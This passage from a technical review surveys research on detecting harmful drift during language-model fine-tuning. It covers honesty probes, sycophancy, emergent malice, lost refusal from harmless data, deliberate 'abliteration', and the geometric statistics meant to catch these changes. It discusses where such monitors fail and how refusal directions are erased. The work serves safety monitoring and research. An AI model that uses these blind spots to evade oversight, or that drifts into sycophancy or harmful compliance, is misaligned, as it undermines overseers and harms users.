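A model can also stop admitting ignorance while still representing the limits of its knowledge. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, and it then invented answers to unanswerable questions more often. They had trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the original model's hidden states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and these probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model. Honesty also recovered substantially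 after only 60 weight updates on examples of admitting ignorance. The probes alone are weaker evidence that the model still represents what it doesn't know, because the unanswerable questions contained false premises and a probe might respond to their odd wording.

Shi and colleagues repaired the model by returning selected neurons to their original weights. On questions about non-existent concepts, the gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 14 to 36 percentage points, so the model wasn't simply refusing more of everything. They chose which layers to repair partly by how far the honesty-related weights had moved relative to their size. This is the closest link yet between a norm statistic and honesty, but finding those weights required examples of honest behaviour, and they did not test the statistic as an early warning.

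Truth directions also persist through ordinary training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on a base Llama model and applied them to its post-trained versions. On six sets of true and false statements, these probes were within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the post-trained models themselves. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result for a fine-tuned Llama 2 chat model. Truth directions are likely to be as stable after dishonest training, but this is unproven because neither fine-tune was harmful. An operator could define a truth direction once and reuse it, but its persistence doesn't show that the model's answers still follow it.

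*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transfer between sycophantic lies and other kinds of falsehood much better in base models than in chat models. A monitor built on a general truth direction could therefore miss a chat model that had started to tell users what they wanted to hear.

### Drift on forgotten facts

Fine-tunes that cause factual errors leave the clearest geometric trace. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in, then tested it on real places it already knew. Some invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely, but the realistic names made it forget far more real facts.

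Kaplan and colleagues measured drift as one minus the cosine between the model's hidden states for a real place before and during training. Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format, whether the training data used random identifiers or lifelike names. It then stayed at that level with random identifiers but climbed to about 11% with lifelike names. A threshold between those values would have separated the two runs, but only after the first epoch, once the model had begun learning the new facts that caused the forgetting.

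They report no alarm or lead time. Drift would also have to outperform a simple behavioural test of asking the model about the same known facts and checking which country it names.

Average cosine might miss this damage because increases and decreases can cancel. Kaplan and colleagues found that the cosines between pairs of known places changed by an average of 0.07 in absolute value. Limiting the weight update by penalising distance from an early snapshot didn't help much, leaving forgetting at about 10 percentage points unless the penalty was strong enough to impede learning. When they instead penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, forgetting fell sharply and drift stayed near 5%.

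The most useful early-warning statistic was the average cosine similarity between the new names and real cities in the original model's last layer, which was available before training started.

| New names | Cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on known places, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Lifelike, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Lifelike, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
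| Lifelike | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Let $k_j$ be the vector for a new subject and $k_h$ the vector for a known one. One training step on the new fact changes the known subject's score for answer $y$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors for $y$ and the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece in proportion to the overlap between the two names. The formula doesn't depend on whether the new fact is true, so accurate new information could do the same damage. The ranking comes from only four kinds of name and one type of fact, but it suggests that an operator could screen a dataset without any labels of harm.

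Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can also reduce accuracy on known facts. During training on the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on 229 known facts rose from 82% to 87% over three epochs, then fell to about 80% by the fifth. An operator who compared only the start and the end would have seen a drop of less than 3 percentage points.

### Effective rank in honest and dishonest adapters

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) comes closest to connecting effective rank with honesty. For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained one LoRA adapter on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then computed the effective rank of their pooled hidden states. The effective rank stayed above 60 in every layer of two Gemma models but fell to about 1.06 in some layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

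Zolfaghari suggests that Llama and Qwen reduce the difference between honest and dishonest answers to nearly one direction. Massive activations are a more likely cause, since Wang measured the same value in a Qwen model without fine-tuning. Zolfaghari also averaged the token vectors of each text. Averaging divides the first token's giant vector by the number of tokens, so texts of different lengths would differ mostly along that vector's direction. Zolfaghari didn't compare rank before and after fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether dishonest training raises or lowers rank.

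Linear probes separated the honest and dishonest variants almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. But in the study's control experiment, they also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on pairs of adapters trained on random data unrelated to honesty. Every LoRA run seems to change the model's internals in a recognisable way, so an operator can't treat a clear difference between two checkpoints as a sign of dishonesty.

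Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from the fingerprint, because the two directions had an average cosine below 0.05. However, if each pair of adapters has its own fingerprint, as may be the case, a low cosine would be expected anyway. The honesty direction also failed on reworded questions, where its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.59.

Anisotropy may differ between honest and deceptive reasoning within one model. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.96 between pairs of honest reasoning traces in Olmo 3 7B, compared with 0.87 between deceptive ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the values were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.94. The comparison involves no fine-tuning, and a monitor that runs the model on a fixed reference text would not measure the model's own reasoning.

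### Persona vectors

Another approach is to choose a trait and track movement along its direction. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in July 2025, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to extract them for sycophancy and hallucination. One system prompt encourages the trait, and another asks the model to be helpful. A judge scores the answers, and the researchers keep coherent answers that scored at least 50 under the first prompt or below 50 under the second. The persona vector at each layer is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

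Nghiem and colleagues, whose seven traits include honesty and sycophancy, measured movement on fixed prompts without generating answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) instead measures it on the models' answers:

$$\Delta_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\big(a_0(x_i,y_i^{\text{new}})-a_0(x_i,y_i^{\text{old}})\big)\cdot v\big]}{\text{SD}_i\big[a_0(x_i,y_i^{\text{old}})\cdot v\big]}.$$

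Here $v$ is the persona vector, $y_i^{\text{old}}$ and $y_i^{\text{new}}$ are the original and fine-tuned models' answers to prompt $x_i$, and $a_0$ is the original model's hidden state when it reads a prompt and answer. A value of 1 means the answers have moved along $v$ by one standard deviation of the original answers. The shift reflects changes in the text, because the original model reads both sets of answers. Computing it also requires generating answers with the fine-tuned model, which removes much of the saving over a behavioural test.

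In one fine-tuned advice model, the shift along the sycophancy direction was −0.02 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the model hadn't become more sycophantic, because that direction barely distinguished answers that mainly pushed back against the user from those that didn't push back at all (AUROC 0.57). The impoliteness direction, by contrast, identified contemptuous answers with an AUROC of 0.98.

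The measured shift also depends on which model processes the answers. Along a direction associated with the usual assistant persona, the same fine-tune shifted by −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed the answers and by about −0.63 when the fine-tuned model did. Thresholds set using one model would not carry over to the other.

Persona vectors can remain usable through much further training, but the strength of their effect depends on the checkpoint they come from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took a direction for malice from various pretraining checkpoints and added it to a finished Olmo 3 chat model. The direction taken after 6 trillion tokens raised the judge's malice score by 19.9 points, while the one taken after 13.1 trillion raised it by 7.0.

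A persona vector, unlike effective rank and anisotropy, has to be built for a named trait, so it may give no warning of a form of dishonesty that nobody has defined.

### Flattery from neutral-looking data

Sycophancy can increase even when the training data contain no flattery. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

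Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. When a more sycophantic model wrote all the preferred answers and a less sycophantic one wrote all the rejected answers, the trained model's rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, it was 0.6%. These two runs would be a demanding test for a geometric monitor because they use the same texts and differ only in the direction of learning. The size of the drift might be similar in both, but the model's representations should shift in opposite ways along a good sycophancy direction.

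A single sycophancy score can also hide changes in which questions a model gives in on. Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 model lineages over 741 checkpoints in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, had a user challenge it and recorded whether the model changed its verdict. Most lineages already gave in before post-training, which raised or lowered their average sycophancy. But post-training largely determined which questions each finished model gave in on most, and these differed between models from the same base.

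Huang and Cai predicted those questions better when they added hidden states to behavioural data from a base model or a sibling trained from the same base, which removed up to a further 26% of the prediction error. They used the difference between hidden states with and without pressure from the user, and they fitted the prediction to the finished model's measured behaviour. Hidden states from neutral reference text might contain none of this information, and an operator monitoring a new run would not yet have the finished model's answers.

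### Hallucination before malice

The most detailed evidence on timing is behavioural. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematical datasets, each in correct, mildly wrong and strongly wrong versions. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, or 210 to 281 per run, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the answers for hallucination and malice on scales from 0 to 100.

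In the harmful medical runs, hallucination rose sharply from step 2 and malice appeared at steps 14 to 16. Park and colleagues report a lag of 18 to 22 checkpoints between the two, or 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets they report are only 12 to 14 steps (six to seven checkpoints) apart. They may have measured the longer lag between later points on the two curves. The shorter lag is the relevant one for an operator who wants to stop a run before malice begins.

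When models were fine-tuned on wrong mathematics, hallucination scores passed 60 while malice scores stayed below 0.75. Treating hallucination as a forecast of malice would have raised false alarms on those runs, although the models had become less reliable. In medical fine-tuning, misalignment can come first, as it did in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs that lost truthfulness. Park and colleagues used one model and a single run per dataset version, so their results can't show how much the timing varies between seeds.

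Hallucination may come first because the wrong medical data teach the model to state falsehoods, so the hallucination score partly measures what the model was trained to do. Park and colleagues propose that hallucination is easier to learn than malice because alignment training suppressed it less deeply, but they did not test this. Their leading indicator also requires generating answers and having a judge score them at every checkpoint. A hallucination persona vector could replace the judge, but it could hardly give an earlier warning, because the behavioural score had already jumped at the first checkpoint after training began.

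## Harmless training data and the loss of refusal

Most of the datasets in the last few sections taught models something false or harmful, but refusal can also weaken during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no bad answers in the data. The refusal direction moves too, but the best side-by-side measurements show it moving as refusal weakens rather than clearly beforehand. Statistics that record only how far a model has moved can miss the loss of refusal.

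### How much refusal disappears

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless instruction data made them more willing to answer harmful requests. According to *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), refusals in that work fell by about 55 percentage points after training on Alpaca.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of Alpaca data on two newer models. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew an answer that a judge model rated unsafe.

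| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning took about 25 weight updates (five passes in batches of 20). A monitor that probed the model every 25 updates would have taken its only reading after the damage. LoRA prevented the early collapse in both models, but Llama had still lost much of its refusal by 5,000 examples.

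A capability test would have partly revealed the problem. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples. Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, although its attack success rate rose by 56 points, so the test would have greatly understated its loss of refusal.

Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusal this much. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a cleaned version of Alpaca and had a judge rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. On one standard set of requests, the models' average scores were between 1.00 and 1.13. Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which may explain much of the difference in results.

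But LoRA does not always preserve refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used it for ten passes over about 16,700 reasoning problems and everyday instructions. Average attack success rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and four of the six test sets disguise the harmful request. Llama 3's harmfulness score rose much more on one disguised set (from 1.0 to 4.8) than on one set of plain requests (from 1.1 to 2.6). *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports attack success of 33% to 46% after LoRA training on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions.

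Some harmless training data can also make a model more harmful, and a content filter may not identify it. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on harmless examples that the starting model tended to refuse. A filter flagged none of them, yet the average harmfulness scores rose to between 2.08 and 2.82. In four matched sets of 100 examples, the starting model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts, and the scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Before training, a developer could therefore count how many of the training prompts the starting model refuses, but this count is a rough guide at best. Across nine other small datasets, its rank correlation with later harm was 0.10, probably because a model can sometimes learn to answer one recognisable kind of prompt without becoming more compliant elsewhere.

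One of these damaged models refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before training. Its behaviour on everyday text showed almost no sign of the damage, so a reference text meant to monitor refusal should include harmful requests.

### Following the refusal direction through training

Du, Fan and colleagues measure the movement of the refusal direction by estimating it again at each checkpoint. The model reads a set of malicious instructions and a set of harmless ones. At a given layer, let $\mu_t$ be the average hidden state at the last token of the malicious instructions at step $t$, and $\nu_t$ the average for the harmless ones. The refusal direction is their difference, and its cosine with the original direction measures the drift:

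$$r_t = \mu_t - \nu_t, \qquad c_t = \frac{r_0\cdot r_t}{\|r_0\|\,\|r_t\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the direction has not changed, and a value near 0 means the new direction is unrelated to the old one. The method requires two labelled sets of prompts but no labelled checkpoints and no generated answers.

The direction drifted in all three of their models, fastest during the first pass through the data, then more slowly. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also large in the later ones.

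Even early drift may come too late to warn of a loss of refusal. The first pass covered about 16,700 examples, and refusal could have weakened long before it ended. Du, Fan and colleagues connect the sharp early drift with earlier reports that fine-tuning does most of its safety damage near the start. Measuring refusal and the cosine together every few updates during that first pass would show whether the drift precedes the loss of refusal.

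The cosine also ignores the length of $r_t$. If the average malicious and harmless prompts start 10 units apart and end 1 unit apart in the same direction, $c_t$ is still 1, even though the model now represents them as much more alike. A monitor should also record $\|r_t\|$, which takes no extra work.

Some evidence suggests that movement along this direction contributes to the damage. Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the training examples' hidden states near their starting positions along the original refusal direction. A mild penalty throughout training cut attack success from 61% to 29% in Llama 2, but only from 71% to 63% in Llama 3. A stronger penalty, applied only early in training, cut it to 20% in Llama 2 and 38% in Llama 3. The stronger penalty also slowed learning of the task while it was applied, so some of its benefit may have come from slower learning early in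 training.

### Rotation, a moving region and compression

Refusal may involve more than one direction in hidden-state space. Asif and Amiri describe a cone-shaped region made of all positively weighted combinations of a few refusal directions. If refusal has this structure, several different changes can weaken it.

Harmful requests may rotate away from the region. If the columns of $B_0$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the original region, and $h_t(x)$ is the hidden state for a harmful request $x$, then

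$$a_t(x) = \frac{\|B_0^{\top}h_t(x)\|}{\|h_t(x)\|}$$

is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the space those vectors span. It falls as the request moves away.

The region itself may also move. To detect this, Asif and Amiri estimate a new set of vectors $B_t$ from the checkpoint and compute

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\|B_0^{\top}B_t\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. These singular values are the cosines of the angles between the old and new spaces, so the result is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular.

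Finally, the hidden states may become compressed within the region, so that they depend mostly on one direction instead of several. Refusal would then be easier to disrupt, because a change to that one direction would affect most of the signal. Asif and Amiri treat compression as part of the change in the region. Their own third mechanism is interference, in which training pushes the hidden states along the refusal directions even though the model could have learned the task in other directions.

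They followed these quantities through 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B.

| Step | Alignment with original region | Movement of region | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

All three columns had changed by the first measurement after the start, so none visibly changed before the others. A geometric alarm might still go off first if the geometry is less noisy than the behavioural test. With 100 test prompts, for example, a rise from 7% to 11% could easily be chance, whereas a movement of 0.07 in the geometry might already be far outside the normal range. When Asif and Amiri trained with a penalty on changes along the refusal directions, the region still moved by 0.11 while attack success reached only 12%, so an alarm set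 at 0.10 would have flagged a fairly safe model.

The evidence for compression is weaker. The largest of four directions supplied an average of 31% of the signal in the original model and 53% after fine-tuning. But the reported entropy of the four shares, 1.25, is too high, because the average entropy cannot exceed about 1.21 if the largest share averages 53%. The discrepancy is small, but the other two models in the comparison have it too.

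### A refusal signal that survives inside the model

Guo and colleagues looked for the point in the network where refusal fails. They applied the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of the likely next words at each stage. After training on 100 harmless examples, words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but words that begin a helpful answer gained strength sooner and ended up stronger. A monitor placed in a middle layer might therefore detect a normal refusal signal in a model that no longer refuses.

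Copying the hidden state after the last layer from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. A large effect is expected there, because that state almost completely determines the next word. Copying earlier states had less effect. This result is more useful, because it means that much of the change must happen late in the network.

Refusal is easy to restore, which is better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful.

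Guo and colleagues also propose a weight-based statistic called sharpness, which measures how strongly a small change to a weight matrix could alter the probability of a given answer. For refusals, the sharpness of the second feed-forward matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. However, sharpness tends to rise when an answer becomes less likely, because the gradient of its log-probability grows, so the increase may be a result of lost refusal. They compared the model only before and after training, which cannot show whether sharpness rises before refusal is lost.

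A simpler measure is the model's prediction error on a fixed refusal sentence placed after each harmful request, which requires no judge or generated answers. In the four matched datasets of Wang, Hu and colleagues, the starting model's error on such a sentence fell from 1.19 to 0.26 per token as its refusal rate rose from 6% to 88%. Those figures compare prompts within one model, so the measure still needs testing across checkpoints. If it also works across checkpoints, it would track refusal the way held-out loss tracks capability, and a geometric alarm would have to outperform it.

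### Guard models and values of exactly zero

Hossain and colleagues make the strongest claim for geometry. They studied guard models, which are language models trained to spot harmful requests before those requests reach another system. They trained three on 2,000 Alpaca examples and compared their hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. Class separation in the table is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups.

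| | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Neither refusal nor compliance | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Class separation | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between averages | 12.2 → 0.0 | 12.3 → 10.0 | 11.0 → 7.9 |
| CKA with original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Drift in safety-related directions | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |

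On LlamaGuard and WildGuard, CKA and class separation did no better than drift at predicting safety behaviour, although Hossain and colleagues conclude that they predict it better. Drift was a poor predictor, since WildGuard drifted least and still lost most of its refusals. But the two models had the same CKA, even though LlamaGuard's refusals increased and WildGuard's nearly vanished. Class separation worsened in LlamaGuard and improved slightly in WildGuard, so it moved in the opposite direction to refusals. The distance between averages fell in all three models, including LlamaGuard, where refusals rose.

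The behavioural measurements are also too coarse to settle the matter. Each refusal rate comes from 20 prompts, so LlamaGuard's apparent improvement is a change from one refusal to three. Hossain and colleagues identified refusals by keyword, which suits guard models badly because they can correctly label a request unsafe without using the words of a refusal. Before fine-tuning, 18 of LlamaGuard's 20 answers fell into neither category. On a larger set of harmful prompts, judged by another guard model, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, which is real damage but less dramatic than the fall in refusals from 35% to 5% suggests.

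Granite Guardian's results may reflect a numerical failure rather than a total collapse of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Its class separation, distance between averages, CKA and cosine similarity with the original states are all zero to two decimal places, whereas damaged hidden states would normally still differ a little from prompt to prompt. If a numerical failure had turned every hidden state into zeros, all four statistics would be zero. The model would also produce nonsense, which fits the 100% of answers that neither refused nor complied, and the drift figure would reflect only the size of the original hidden states.

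Hossain and colleagues don't mention this possibility, though the collapse could still be real. They could test this by checking whether the hidden states for different prompts are identical and by repeating the run with another seed. Until then, the Granite Guardian result is weak evidence that harmless data erase the geometry of refusal. It is also no evidence of early warning, because the study compares the models only before and after training.

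### Distance travelled and direction of travel

Lu and colleagues showed in the stress test described earlier that harm can increase without more drift. A bigger problem for a drift alarm is that, in the same test, harmless training on an ordinary task moved the hidden states further than the harmful training did. Distance between weights was just as misleading. As the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, the distance from the starting weights went from 0.90 to 0.88, while harmless training produced a distance of more than 2. Any distance threshold low enough to catch the harmful model would also have flagged the harmless one.

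Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the movement small, so they showed that harm can occur with little movement, but not that it usually does. In Nghiem and colleagues' matched misalignment runs, training on harmful answers caused more drift than training on harmless ones within each model.

The choice of layer to measure also matters. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, training on partly harmful data led to harmful answers 68% of the time. The rate was about 6% when they kept the final hidden state for one harmful request near its original value, but stayed above 50% with similar constraints on earlier layers. Drift in the last layer on harmful requests is therefore a more promising statistic than average drift over neutral text.

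Another option is to measure movement in a direction known to be dangerous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained a copy of the starting model on harmful examples and took the resulting change in its weights, $V$, as the danger direction. For a run with weights $\theta_t$, they tracked

$$p_t = \frac{(\theta_t-\theta_0)\cdot V}{\|V\|} = \|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\cos\varphi_t,$$

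where $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the run's weight change and the danger direction.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, $p_t$ rose from 0 to about 6 while a safety score for the model's answers fell only from 5 to 4. Then $p_t$ grew more slowly and the score dropped below 1. An operator watching $p_t$ could have acted before the steeper drop, so this is the best evidence that $p_t$ can give a useful early warning in harmless fine-tuning. But the safety score was already falling in the early phase, so a sensitive behavioural test might have given the same warning. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same two phases with Dolly but declined more evenly with Alpaca. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a low learning rate to get smooth curves, and a faster run would leave less time to react.

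In the formula, $p_t$ also increases with the total distance travelled, even if the angle never changes. Distance alone does not explain the movement towards danger, because movement along a separately constructed safety direction stayed near zero. But the danger direction and the harmless runs both came from supervised fine-tuning, whereas the safety direction came from preference training, so some of the movement towards danger may be common to all supervised fine-tuning. A fixed threshold also might not work across datasets. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, the same model ended at about 8 along one danger direction with a safety score of 3.8.

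Wang, Hu and colleagues compared weight updates from ordinary harmless data, harmless data that weakened refusal, and two harmful datasets. In the attention layers' value matrices, the update from the data that weakened refusal had cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.14 with the two harmful updates, compared with 0.29 and 0.11 for the ordinary data. Ordinary harmless data thus also moves the weights somewhat towards a harmful model, and similarity over whole matrices hardly distinguished the two harmless datasets. The difference was somewhat clearer in the 5% of weights where the two harmless updates differed most, but finding those weights required both fine-tuning runs.

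The direction of a weight update was more useful than its length for judging individual training examples. For each example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues computed the weight change from one training step and scaled the change in each matrix to length 1. The risk score is the scaled change's component along the danger direction minus its component along the safety direction. They ranked the Dolly examples by this score and trained Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000. Attack success was 71% for the highest-risk group and 3% for the lowest. Without the scaling, the gap between those groups shrank to 13 points, partly because examples with short answers got high scores whether or not they were dangerous.

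A developer could use such scores to remove risky examples before training, but this requires harmful data to build the directions and a starting model whose safety responds to them. Screening may also fail under aggressive training. Guo and colleagues used two older gradient-based methods to pick 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Full fine-tuning on those examples still produced attack success rates between 53% and 71%.

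## Deliberate refusal removal and the rank of a change

Training on harmless data can weaken refusal by accident, but people also remove refusal on purpose, and the internal change can then be very small. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction made chat models mostly stop refusing harmful requests.

People call models altered in this way "abliterated", and such models are common on Hugging Face, where anyone can share a model. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models there had the word in their names in November 2026, and that users had downloaded some of them millions of times. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July. The first count uses names and the second uses tags, so the difference between them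 doesn't measure growth.

Erasing a direction doesn't require a training run, so there may be no series of checkpoints to search for an early warning. A statistic could still reveal the change afterwards, though lost refusal is easy to find by asking the model a few harmful questions. Harabor and colleagues raise the harder problem of detecting whether someone has also given an abliterated model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. The model's weights already differ from the original's, so a user would have trouble noticing the addition.

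### What one lost direction does to effective rank

A short calculation shows why a statistic for the whole model may miss the loss of refusal. Suppose the refusal direction is one of the principal directions of the hidden states on the reference text and holds a share $q$ of the variance. Suppose also that the change removes all of this variance and leaves the other eigenvalues alone. Each remaining share then grows by a factor of $1/(1-q)$, and the entropy of the spectrum goes from $H$ to

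$$H' = \frac{H - h(q)}{1-q}, \qquad h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q),$$

where $h$ is the binary entropy.

Wang measured a covariance effective rank of 192 in the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, which gives $H = \log 192 \approx 5.257$. If $q$ is 0.01, then $h(q)$ is about 0.056 and $H'$ is about 5.254, so the effective rank falls to about 191.3. This drop of 0.7 is less than half the spread of 1.6 between healthy seeds in Wang's study.

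| Share of variance lost | Effective rank afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 191.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.52% (1/192) | 191.0 | −1.0 |
| 1% | 191.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.4% | 192.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 205 | +13 |
| 10% | 240 | +48 |

Under these assumptions, losing one direction lowers effective rank by at most 1. The largest fall comes when $q$ is 1/192, the share each direction would have if 192 directions were equal. When $q$ is above about 1.4%, effective rank rises, because the rest of the spectrum is more even without such a dominant direction. An alarm for falling rank would miss the change in every row of the table.

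These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on an abliterated model. A real refusal direction may not coincide with a principal direction, and the change would also affect later layers.

The choice of reference prompts largely determines $q$. Let a fraction $f$ of the prompts be harmful, and let the harmful and harmless groups lie a distance $D$ apart along the refusal direction. The gap between the groups adds

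$$f(1-f)\,D^2$$

to the variance in that direction. It adds nothing if no prompt is harmful, about $0.01D^2$ if 1% are and $0.25D^2$ if half are. If this gap were the only source of variance along the direction, a share of 5% with half the prompts harmful would shrink to about 0.2% with 1% harmful. An operator who wants effective rank to respond to lost refusal should therefore include many harmful requests and watch for a rise as well as a fall.

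*The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* (Gupta, 2026) discusses an experiment in which fine-tuning on data that degrade safety left the effective rank of a model's activations on harmful prompts higher than harmless fine-tuning did. The loss of a dominant direction could explain the difference, but so could other changes, since Wang's repeated-data runs also raised rank.

An operator who has harmful prompts can use more direct measurements than rank. One is the variance along the original refusal direction, which would fall to zero in every row of the table, however small its initial share.

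### The difference between two models' activations

Comparing a modified model with the original can make a small change much easier to see. If erasing one direction is the only change at a given layer, the two models' hidden states there differ only along that direction. The matrix of differences then has rank one, even if the direction held just 0.1% of the variance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in such differences, and that simple tools are enough to identify the subject from them.

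Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, studied the opposite change, in which training turns a base model into a chat model that refuses. For prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the matrix of paired differences is

$$M = \big[\,h_{\text{chat}}(x_1)-h_{\text{base}}(x_1),\ \dots,\ h_{\text{chat}}(x_n)-h_{\text{base}}(x_n)\,\big].$$

The hidden states come from the last token of 200 harmful requests. Nakamura defines "effective rank" as the number of leading components that hold 95% of the total squared singular values. This is close to Wang's $k_{95}$, but Nakamura doesn't subtract the mean, so the values aren't comparable with the 192 above.

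The usual way of forming this matrix mixes the effect of training with the effect of the input format. Chat models normally receive text in a template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, while base models normally receive plain text. The table shows the results when Nakamura gave both models the template. It converts the reported ratios into numbers of components, averaged over layers.

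| Components needed for 95% | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template for the chat model only | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template for both models | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Template for both, mean subtracted | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Differences in formatting had inflated the rank of the change by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Formatting the reference text identically at every checkpoint avoids this problem within a single fine-tuning run. This matters most for runs that start from a base model and teach it a chat format.

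Subtracting the mean had an even larger effect, in the other direction. Much of the change was one shift common to all the prompts, and without it the remaining differences spread over 78 components instead of 12. The count also varied by layer. In three of Qwen's layers, it was 5, 19 and 49 without centring.

### Recovering the refusal direction

Matching the format corrected the rank of the change but didn't isolate refusal. The largest direction of the corrected matrix had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, because it mostly reflected a shift that also appeared on harmless prompts. Nakamura therefore computed the same differences for 200 harmless factual questions and subtracted their average from every column of the matrix. The cosine rose to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen.

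Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. Let $r_{\text{chat}}$ be the chat model's average hidden state on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, and $r_{\text{base}}$ the same for the base model. The average column of the control-subtracted matrix is then exactly

$$r_{\text{chat}} - r_{\text{base}},$$

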